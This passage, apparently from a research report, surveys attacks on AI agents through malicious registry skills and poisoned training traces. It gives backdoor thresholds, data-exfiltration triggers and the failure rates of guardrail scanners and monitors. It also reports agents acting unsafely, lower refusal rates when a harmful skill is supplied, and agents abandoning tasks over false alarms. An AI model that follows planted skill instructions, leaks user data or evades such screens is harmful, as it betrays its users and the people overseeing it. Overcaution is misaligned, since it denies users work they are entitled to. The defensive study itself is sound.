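Whether a bad skill does harm depends partly on the agent that loads it. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSkillRisk*, using 263 risky skills from public sites. They started with 175,891 skills, used a scanner and language models to find candidates, and had experts review each one they kept. Of the 263, 139 were obviously malicious and 124 were risky only in some circumstances, for example if the agent used them to do more than the user had authorised.

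Each skill came with an innocent task that the agent could complete safely. The agents worked in an isolated environment with invented credentials and imitation online services, so an attempted theft left a record but did no damage. A language model then judged whether the agent had acted unsafely and whether it had warned the user. These are five of the 15 combinations of model and harness:

| Model and harness | Acted unsafely | Warned and finished safely | Warned and gave up the task |
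|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 17.1% | 53.6% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 17.9% | 36.1% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 19.4% | 73.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 26.6% | 64.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 52.9% | 15.6% | 0% |

In the remaining runs, the agent either finished safely without a warning or had a technical failure. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted unsafely about equally often, but Sonnet abandoned more than a third of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually found a safe way to finish.

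Every skill in the test was chosen because it was risky, so the best agent's 17% doesn't measure the risk of using public skills in general. But the agents had an advantage that ordinary agents may lack, because their instructions told them to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks.

Agents acted unsafely with 22.0% of the obviously malicious skills on average, and with 35.6% of the skills whose risk depended on the situation. The rate was 18.5% for skills that tried to send data to an outsider and 50.0% for skills that tried to gain more authority than the task required. It was nearly as high for skills that tried to take control of the agent itself, but that figure is uncertain because *OpenSkillRisk Dataset* (2026) lists only 13 of them.

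Newer models can still fail against skills built to deceive them. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), such skills caused harm in 61% to 80% of SkillsBench tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Liu, Hui and colleagues also tried defending agents with a guard skill that explains how to recognise risky skills. When agents could choose whether to open it, the rate of unsafe actions fell by only 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that has not noticed a risk has little reason to consult a guide to risks. Loading the guard skill before every task worked much better, reducing the rate from 20.5% to 7.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 43.7% to 22.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

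Always loading the guard caused many false alarms. On 40 harmless skills, agents were overcautious 22.5% of the time with it, compared with 1.9% when they chose whether to load it. The researchers also based the guard on the benchmark's own list of risks, so it might help less against new kinds of attack.

### Skills that are openly harmful

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues examined 98,440 skills from ClawHub and skills.rest in March 2026 and classified 4.9% as harmful in purpose (8.8% on ClawHub and 3.5% on skills.rest). They used 21 categories based on the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model scored each skill's risk in every category, using only the skill's name, description and section headings.

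About a third of the harmful skills were in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where the policies allow AI assistance if a qualified person reviews the result and the user discloses the use of AI. One skill calculated the risk of death for patients in intensive care. It was professionally written and used established medical scores, but did not require a clinician's review. Many people would call this skill incomplete rather than harmful. Excluding the skills in these fields, 3.2% of all skills were harmful, in categories such as cyberattacks, fraud and privacy violations.

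The classifier had a precision of 74% and a recall of 92% on 500 skills that two people labelled. But the sample included only skills with a risk score of at least 0.5, and the cut-off for calling a skill harmful was 0.6. The classifier would have missed any harmful skills that scored below 0.5, and the recall figure doesn't count them. If there were any, the true recall is lower than 92%.

Users of ClawHub did not avoid harmful skills, which had a median of 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. Download counts do not show what people did with the skills, and some of the people who downloaded them may have been security professionals or researchers.

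A harmful skill can also make a model less likely to refuse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 200 skills, 62 of which they wrote themselves to fill rare categories. They recorded how often the models refused:

| What the model received | Refusals, all skills | Refusals, prohibited uses only |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request and no skill | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| The same request with a matching skill | 42.4% | 65.0% |
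| The skill, with a request to plan its intended use | 9.8% | 14.7% |

The comparison between the first two rows is more informative because only the skill changes. In the last row, the user never states a harmful goal, and a model can produce a plan largely by rearranging the skill's contents, so some of those plans may have given the user little new help. The models also did not carry out the plans they wrote.

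The registries' safeguards mainly targeted attacks on users. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, ClawHub checked skills for malware, dangerous links and hidden instructions, but did not assess whether their stated function was acceptable. Skills.rest told users that it scanned submissions automatically and reviewed them manually, yet openly harmful skills were still available there. Some disappeared after the researchers reported them.

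Jiang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries check skills against a written usage policy and have experts review the most sensitive categories before publication. A ban on all cyberattack tools would exclude the company's password tester, so the rules would need to be more precise. A registry could accept skills for testing systems the user is authorised to test, and refuse those that advertise access to other people's accounts or explain how to avoid being caught. An attacker could still misuse an accepted skill, but security professionals would not lose a tool they need.

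## Judging the risk of poisoned demonstrations in training data

Attackers can also poison demonstrations, which may leave a backdoor in any model trained on them. In one experiment, adding 100 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones was enough to create a backdoor, and the poisoned agents still did their ordinary work.

### How a few traces can teach a backdoor

Suppose a company trains an agent to process expense reports, using thousands of recorded runs. In a few of these runs, the report has an unusual feature, called the trigger, and the recorded agent sends the report to an outside server before finishing the job. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the recorded actions, so it learns to send out reports that contain the trigger. The other runs show correct actions for reports without the trigger, so the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changes.

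Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never include it. Even when the trigger is present, the agent can produce the right total, because it takes the harmful action and then continues with the task.

Adding clean traces may not dilute the poison, and can even strengthen it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain this with a regression model. In simplified form, a model's tendency to misbehave is

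s = u + vc,

where c is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, u is the contribution of the task itself, and v is the contribution of the trigger. Poisoned examples push u + v towards 1, but this leaves open how much comes from each. Clean examples of the same task push u towards 0, so v has to account for the bad behaviour. The model then misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

Clarke and colleagues tested this with lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting a list contained the same name. A second model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training set, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists,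 with no ordinary ones, produced at most 4% German answers.

Number lists are very different from agent runs, but the same pattern appeared in an image classifier and in a model trained on examples of cheating at tasks. A developer could therefore train a model on one contributor's traces alone to check them, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding the other contributors' traces to the training data.

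### Three ways to poison an agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three points at which an attacker could interfere with an agent's training:

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed traces | Some of the traces in the training set | They added poisoned traces to a clean set |
| Compromised base model | A model that developers download and train further | They trained a backdoored model on clean data |
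| Compromised collection environment | A web page or tool that an agent uses during recording | They hid instructions there, which the recorded agent followed |

The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent helps customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks for an agent that works in a web browser. For the τ-Bench training data, a large model attempted 500 shop tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept 4,000 successful runs. The web data consisted of 45,000 samples, each a single observation and the action that followed it, so a poisoned web sample is one step rather than a whole run as in τ-Bench.

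The trained models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (weights) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In most tests the harmful action was sending a customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent took the harmful action when the trigger was present.

### How many poisoned traces it took

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on τ-Bench rose very suddenly:

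| Poisoned traces | As a share of 4,000 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

In the web data, 225 samples (0.5%) was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 samples (1%) gave 99.1% attack success.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, attack success was 47.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% for each of the three larger models. The backdoor also carried over to other kinds of tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned it from 200 shop traces misbehaved in 82% of airline tasks, but the smallest model did so in only 1%.

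An attacker who controlled the collection environment could poison the data without contributing any of it. Instructions hidden in a tool's output led to 200 poisoned traces in the τ-Bench set, and instructions hidden in web pages led to 1,242 poisoned samples among 54,000. The poisoned web samples had passed two automated checks, in which language models worked out the goal of each run and judged whether the run made sense. After training, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7% of the time on WebArena.

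In these environment tests, the trigger was the attacker's instructions. Some models follow such instructions without any poisoning, so Boisvert and colleagues also tested models that had not been trained on the poisoned traces. The attack succeeded against these models 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% of the time on WebArena. Training on the poisoned traces made the agents much more likely to follow instructions that they sometimes followed anyway.

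### Task success and further training

Poisoned models did much better at ordinary tasks than untrained ones:

| τ-Bench training data | Task success, 3 billion parameters | Task success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| Clean traces | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 39.1% |

Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned models match clean ones, but every poisoned model in the table did somewhat worse than its clean counterpart, although chance could explain most of the gaps. The gap would be little help to a developer who had only the poisoned data, because they would have no clean model for comparison. They would see success rise from 22.6% to 35.4% and probably be satisfied with the result.

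Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data. But the researchers had trained these models on sets that were 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, so the test does not show how well a backdoor from 100 traces would survive.

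An older attack, BadAgent, has the same limitation. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), BadAgent's success rate generally stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning, but half of the original training data in its main experiments was poisoned.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, also failed to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a model trained with 5% poison and rewarded it for completing 200 clean shop tasks. After three rounds, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model never took the harmful action and the training never discouraged it.

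### What guardrail models caught

A developer could try to remove poisoned traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives recall followed by the false positive rate:

| Guardrail model | Contributed traces, τ-Bench | Contributed traces, web | Compromised environment, τ-Bench | Compromised environment, web |
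|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

AprielGuard did well in one case, catching 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned web samples from the compromised environment without a false alarm. Those samples contained the attacker's instructions, which probably made them easier to detect. AprielGuard would still have missed about 380 of them, more than the 225 poisoned samples that had an effect in the test of contributed traces.

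GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench traces because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers. In poisoned traces, it often flagged those details too and missed the attack. The researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the right step.

The recall a screen needs depends on how many poisoned traces there are. If N traces are poisoned and the screen has recall r, then N(1 − r) remain. To get down to T traces, the screen needs

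r ≥ 1 − T/N.

A screen needs 80% recall to reduce 200 poisoned traces to 40, the number that had no measured effect. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest recall on the τ-Bench environment set, 20.8%, which would leave 158 poisoned traces. That is well above the 100 that gave 97% attack success, though both thresholds come from the test of contributed traces. On contributed traces, the model's recall was only 7.8%, which would leave 184. If an attacker submitted 1,000 poisoned traces, the screen would need 96% recall to leave 40.

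GPT-OSS-Safeguard would also raise many false alarms. In a set of 3,800 clean and 200 poisoned traces, it would flag about 1,911 clean traces and 42 poisoned ones, for a precision of 2%.

Combining several such screens would not solve the problem. Suppose a developer used seven guardrails with these error rates, whose mistakes were independent, and discarded every trace that at least one of them flagged. About 39 poisoned traces would remain, along with only 28 of the 3,800 clean ones.

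Boisvert and colleagues also tried a program that looks for backdoors in a model's weights and internal activity. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena samples, partly because the examples of normal activity they gave it differed from the tasks it had to classify.

### Why 40 traces is not a safe limit

The 0% result for 40 traces comes from 345 attempts, three at each of 115 tasks. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 0.5%, a test of this size would still find no misbehaviour about 18% of the time. At that rate, an agent that handled a million triggered requests would produce 5,000 leaks.

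The threshold also depends on how a developer trains the model. In the τ-Bench experiments, the model saw each poisoned trace five times during training. More or fewer rounds might give a different result from the same 40 traces. The trigger also matters, because in the web tests the models learned triggers that read like normal text much more easily than random strings.

Later experiments found both lower and higher thresholds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to an existing model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a command-line agent to leak access keys when a trigger is present.

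| Experiment | Little or partial effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | 80 traces (1.0% attack success) | 100 traces (97.1%) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | 225 single steps (the first effect) | 454 single steps (99.1%) |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 15 examples (31%) | 24 examples (over 90%) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fewer than 750 conversations (never reached 90%) | About 1,000 conversations (often 90% or more) |

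Near a threshold, chance strongly affects whether poisoning works. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same amounts of clean and poisoned data, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. In the adapter experiments, some selections of 22 poisoned examples produced an effective backdoor and others did not. A developer who screened a collection down to 40 poisoned traces would not know whether the remaining ones were weak or strong examples.

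Counting poisoned data by demonstration can be misleading. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack that replaced five of a robot model's 500 training demonstrations. The training program cut every demonstration into short sequences of eight actions, so each of the five supplied many training examples.

### Whether the number or the share matters

Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data within each benchmark, so we can't tell from their results whether the number of poisoned traces or their share of the data matters. For example, their 100 poisoned traces were also 2.5% of the clean set.

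In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, as is usual, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

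Souly and colleagues found the same in fine-tuning. They used poisoned examples to teach Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, alongside 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar. They did not test agents.

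Pallakonda and colleagues carried out 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The poisoning failed with 750 poisoned conversations, even when they made up 49% of the data. When the researchers grouped the runs by the share of poisoned data instead of the number of poisoned conversations, they found no steady trend. But their largest clean set was only about four times the size of their smallest, so this is a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

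The share of poisoned conversations did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the harmful action in at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations were the majority. The clean conversations gave the models examples of when not to take the harmful action, as in Clarke and colleagues' explanation.

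The strongest evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They gave models a hidden preference for a person, country or religion by training them on short answers that never mentioned it. Two training sets that were both 40% poisoned, one with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers and the other with 4,000 and 6,000, instilled the preference about equally well.

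The disagreement may come from the kind of behaviour tested. A backdoor has a trigger that separates poisoned examples from clean ones, so clean data need not contradict it. The fondness in this test had no trigger, so every clean answer pulled the model back towards its normal attitudes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also suggests that no single rule holds everywhere, because the effect of poison in its mathematical model scales differently under different conditions. For backdoors from contributed traces, it is safer to plan around the number of poisoned traces.

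### What this means for contributor caps

A collection can limit how many entries it accepts from each contributor. If an attack needs T poisoned traces and the cap is c, the attacker needs at least T/c accounts. Suppose the cap is 20 and an attack on a collection of 4,000 traces needs 100 of them. The number of accounts needed as the collection grows depends on whether number or share matters:

| Size of collection | Accounts needed if the number matters (100 traces) | Accounts needed if the share matters (2.5%) |
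|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 5 | 50 |
| 400,000 | 5 | 500 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of demonstrations that are poisoned, the collection becomes safer as it grows, and the operator could relax the cap over time. But if success depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations, growth doesn't protect the collection against an attacker with five accounts.

A percentage cap would be a mistake in that case. A 1% limit allows each person 40 traces in a collection of 4,000, but 1,000 in a collection of 100,000. With 1,000 traces, one contributor could produce every backdoor in the table of thresholds above. A small fixed cap is more cautious because it works under either answer.

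Caps are useful only if extra accounts are hard to get. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker could get 250 poisoned documents into a language model's training data by posting comments on between 100,000 and a million web pages, and that automated commenting makes this feasible. An attacker prepared to do that could easily set up five email addresses. Interviews or identity checks would make extra accounts harder to get, but they would also turn away some honest contributors.

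A cap on recordings per person can also exclude a lot of good work. A limit of 40 would have excluded at least 39% of the AgentNet project's accepted uploads.

Developers can avoid some of this loss by keeping every trace in the collection and limiting the number from each contributor only when they select training data. Taking a random sample also helps if the risk depends on the number of poisoned traces. A random sample of 4,000 traces from a collection of 20,000 that includes 200 poisoned ones would contain about 40 of them.

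Neither cap stops an attacker who controls a web page or tool. If 100 honest contributors each recorded one run on the same compromised page, they could produce 100 poisoned traces. Operators should therefore record which sites and tools appear in each trace, and developers should also limit how many traces involve any one site or tool.

### Defences that worked better

Screening the data can fail even when the defender knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on their poisoned answers. In one, a language model given a full description of the attack removed suspicious answers. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. None of the defences consistently stopped the attack. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed the attack but did worse when the behaviour had a trigger.

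Checking what an agent does has worked better. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. If a small classifier rates the call as potentially dangerous, a language model checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies it. The monitor caught every instance of the harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. It added about half a second per call on average.

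All the harmful calls in this test were the same command, so the perfect recall may not hold for other attacks. If false alarms were independent, an agent that makes 20 calls per task would trigger at least one in about 30% of tasks. Boisvert and colleagues had less success with two guardrails that monitored agents as they ran. In their test of compromised web pages, the better guardrail reduced the attack success rate only from 91.7% to 84.6%.

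Pallakonda and colleagues also detected backdoors before release by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. At the higher temperature, backdoored models produced the harmful call in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. A clean model never did so in 12,000 attempts. A developer can run this test on a newly trained agent, but needs some way to recognise a harmful call.

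Another method compared how far training had moved the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one. The poisoned model's weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far. The method requires a clean model trained in the same way, which a developer with only a suspect collection can't easily produce. If a developer finds a backdoor, further training can sometimes remove it. The defensive fine-tuning in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) erased about 56% of backdoors, and an unlearning step then removed almost all the rest.

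Evidence about defences is still thin. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. Only 278 of these (42%) came with a direct test.

### How far the experiments apply to real collections

Boisvert and colleagues used small open models that are now about two years old, and their web agents completed only about one task in six. They planted the poison themselves and knew which format the training program would accept. They poisoned models only through fine-tuning and used reinforcement learning as a later test. A developer with a much larger model, different data or a longer training process could see a stronger or weaker effect.

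Later work removes some of these limits. Draganov and colleagues changed the attitudes of GPT-4.1, a much more capable commercial model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the text used for models' initial training, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests containing the more effective kind of trigger. The backdoor remained after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

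That attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than any contributor could slip into a curated set of traces. With 2,500 documents and the less effective kind of trigger, the result fell to 1.4%. Ordinary prose that described the harmful behaviour as a fact also worked much better than recorded conversations, which gave only 3.2% under the conditions that produced the 92.7% result. Written skills and documents may therefore be a greater risk than traces if developers collect them from the web for initial training.

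Researchers created the poison in all of these experiments, and none documents a criminal backdooring a working agent through contributed traces. Microsoft's security researchers consider the threat serious enough to warn about. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some people openly want to corrupt training data, although making chatbots useless is a different aim from planting a hidden backdoor in an agent.

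The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A backdoored agent passes ordinary tests, and its user may never learn that it sent data elsewhere. Even if someone noticed a leak, it would be hard to trace to a contributor.

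## Screening submissions automatically

OpenClaw runs security scans on thousands of new and updated skills every day. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 77.9% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. The automatic scans may be the only checks these skills get, since there is no public sign that a person has examined them.

### What each kind of check reads

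A malware check compares a skill's files with known malicious software. ClawHub has used VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, the registry packs the skill into a ZIP archive, calculates the archive's digest and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has not analysed that archive, the registry uploads it. Antivirus programs are good at recognising known viruses and web addresses with a bad reputation. But they would find no malware if a thief added a sentence to the expense skill telling the agent to email each report to a stranger.

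Pattern rules search text and code for suspicious features, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. They take a fraction of a second per skill but can't establish why a suspicious feature is there. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose rule sets on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Both raised more alerts per harmless skill than per malicious skill (an average of 106 against 60 with one set, and 12 against 6 with the other), so an operator can't rank skills by counting alerts.

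A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and assess whether the access they need fits the skill's purpose. For example, it might flag a skill that is meant to add up expenses but also sends emails. However, many legitimate skills install programs or use access keys, and language models often flag these too.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, compared scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A language model wrote most of the malicious ones, and the researchers kept each of these only if it did harm when an agent ran it. These are six of the 12 configurations they tested:

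| Scanner | Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Mainly malware signatures | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |

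Most of the language-model scanners did worse on attacks in instructions than on attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and only 35.8% of attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's answers. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what role to take and what to write, so the scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the user.

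VirusTotal's recall was 66 points higher on the 703 malicious skills from public sources. Two accounts had published 81% of these, and most of the skills used the same trick, requiring the user to install a fake program first. A scanner's success against one campaign is therefore a poor predictor of its success against the next.

The last kind of check runs the skill in a sandbox, an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues gave an agent up to five minutes to try each skill with dummy files. Software recorded network traffic, file changes and system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system). The agent skipped dangerous steps but noted what the skill had told it to do. Another language model then weighed the evidence:

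| Evidence available to the model | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills wrongly flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record improved both figures, but running the skill may not be the only reason. The agent in the sandbox used Claude Opus 4.8, so the record also contained a capable model's comments on the instructions. The test included only 60 harmless skills, so the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

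A sandbox run can miss an attack that waits for a certain date or needs a real account. It can also miss instructions that only change what the agent tells the user, since these leave no trace in the system calls. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox tests the most accurate evidence but say they are hard to run on a whole registry. According to an audit report on ClawHub, the registry's own review does not run submitted skills.

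Attackers also adapt their skills to get past known scanners, and Unit 42 found one on ClawHub that had done so.

### How ClawHub combines its scanners

ClawHub added VirusTotal scanning in February 2026, after the ClawHavoc attacks. TechInformed reported that the registry at first automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model classified as benign and put warnings on suspicious ones. A VirusTotal result could therefore come from either an antivirus program or a language model.

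By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners: VirusTotal, its own pattern rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. SkillSpector combines rules with a language model that looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions, and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it actually does. Its findings are advisory and do not block a skill.

ClawScan, an agent that mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, received all three results, along with information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. It could also inspect the skill itself. It then labelled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and produced a Skill Card describing the skill's abilities and source.

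The pipeline has changed since then. The July configuration described in OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) used only SkillSpector and the pattern rules, and GPT-5.5 gave the verdict. OpenClaw kept VirusTotal's results as background information. The registry's current audit page combines ClawScan's own analysis with findings from SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.

AI-Infra-Guard cannot yet inspect compiled Python files, so OpenClaw has ClawHub reject any skill that contains them. This rule is sensible for a registry because an author can usually supply the source code instead.

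The audit page gives each skill a risk level, which describes how much the skill could do with its permissions, and a separate status, which indicates how users should respond. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might have a medium risk level and the status "Review" even if it shows no sign of malice.

### Why the three scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues studied the May pipeline's results for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them. Of these flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection.

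The disagreement is less strange than it looks, because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the pattern rules. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, 91% were flagged by SkillSpector. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, more than the roughly 167 expected if they had flagged skills independently at these rates. But none of the scanners comes close to replacing the other two.

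The final verdicts show a clearer pattern:

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Pattern rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal accounts for most of the malicious verdicts because much of the evidence for them was malware in bundled files, which SkillSpector did not fully inspect. A skill can have harmless-looking instructions but a virus in an attached program. The suspicious verdicts mostly concern excessive permissions or poor disclosure, which antivirus programs do not check for.

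One of the suspicious skills controlled Roku television devices and came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as advertised but could also receive commands through Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them. By contrast, ClawScan rated another skill clean even though SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. That skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer. It used the user's existing login, but this was openly disclosed.

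A flag from VirusTotal was weak evidence of malice. Of the 5,225 skills it flagged, only 150 (2.9%) were judged malicious, while 1,847 were judged clean. Another 50 skills that no scanner had flagged were judged malicious based on their origin, metadata or moderation history.

Some skills were also judged malicious for reasons that had little to do with attacks on users. One openly offered to get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots. This is a harmful purpose, as defined earlier, and a developer who trained a malware detector on that label would teach it to flag harmful purposes instead of attacks on users.

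### Why a model's verdict is not ground truth

Koc and colleagues call the verdicts silver labels, meaning that an automatic system assigned them and nobody has checked them individually. ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before giving its verdict, so the 72.8% does not measure how many malicious skills VirusTotal catches. If a false alarm from VirusTotal led ClawScan to flag a harmless skill, the dataset would count it as a correct detection by both. SkillSpector and ClawScan also both use language models, which may make the same mistakes.

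Verdicts can depend on which model does the screening. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that checks a skill for malicious patterns, compares its documentation with its code, and looks for dangerous combinations with other skills. Guo, Chen and colleagues ran the system with eight language models on ClawHub's 20 most-downloaded skills. The share of skills marked "conditional", meaning that a person should review them, ranged from 5% with GPT-5.2-Codex to 45% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only one skill received this verdict from all eight models. Guo, Chen and colleagues present this agreement as a sign of robustness, but the models could all be wrong about that skill.

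SkillProbe has no published recall or precision because its developers did not compare its verdicts with known answers. They report that over 90% of the 2,500 most popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but this includes the 59.8% that SkillProbe approved with minor comments. It rated only 30.4% as conditional.

SkillProbe's search for combinations addresses a risk that the other scanners ignore. One skill might fetch text from the web and another might run any text it receives as a command, so an attacker could exploit the pair even if each skill is reasonable alone. SkillProbe found 499 skills with such features and drew 75,373 links between them. But it linked any two skills that shared a type of risk, and nobody tested whether the linked pairs could cause harm together.

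Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, which is a much broader category than malice. Adjusted for how the skills were sampled, the results were:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
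|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Pattern rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 15.5% |

The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. These rates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, so newer skills may differ.

### Reading the surrounding repository

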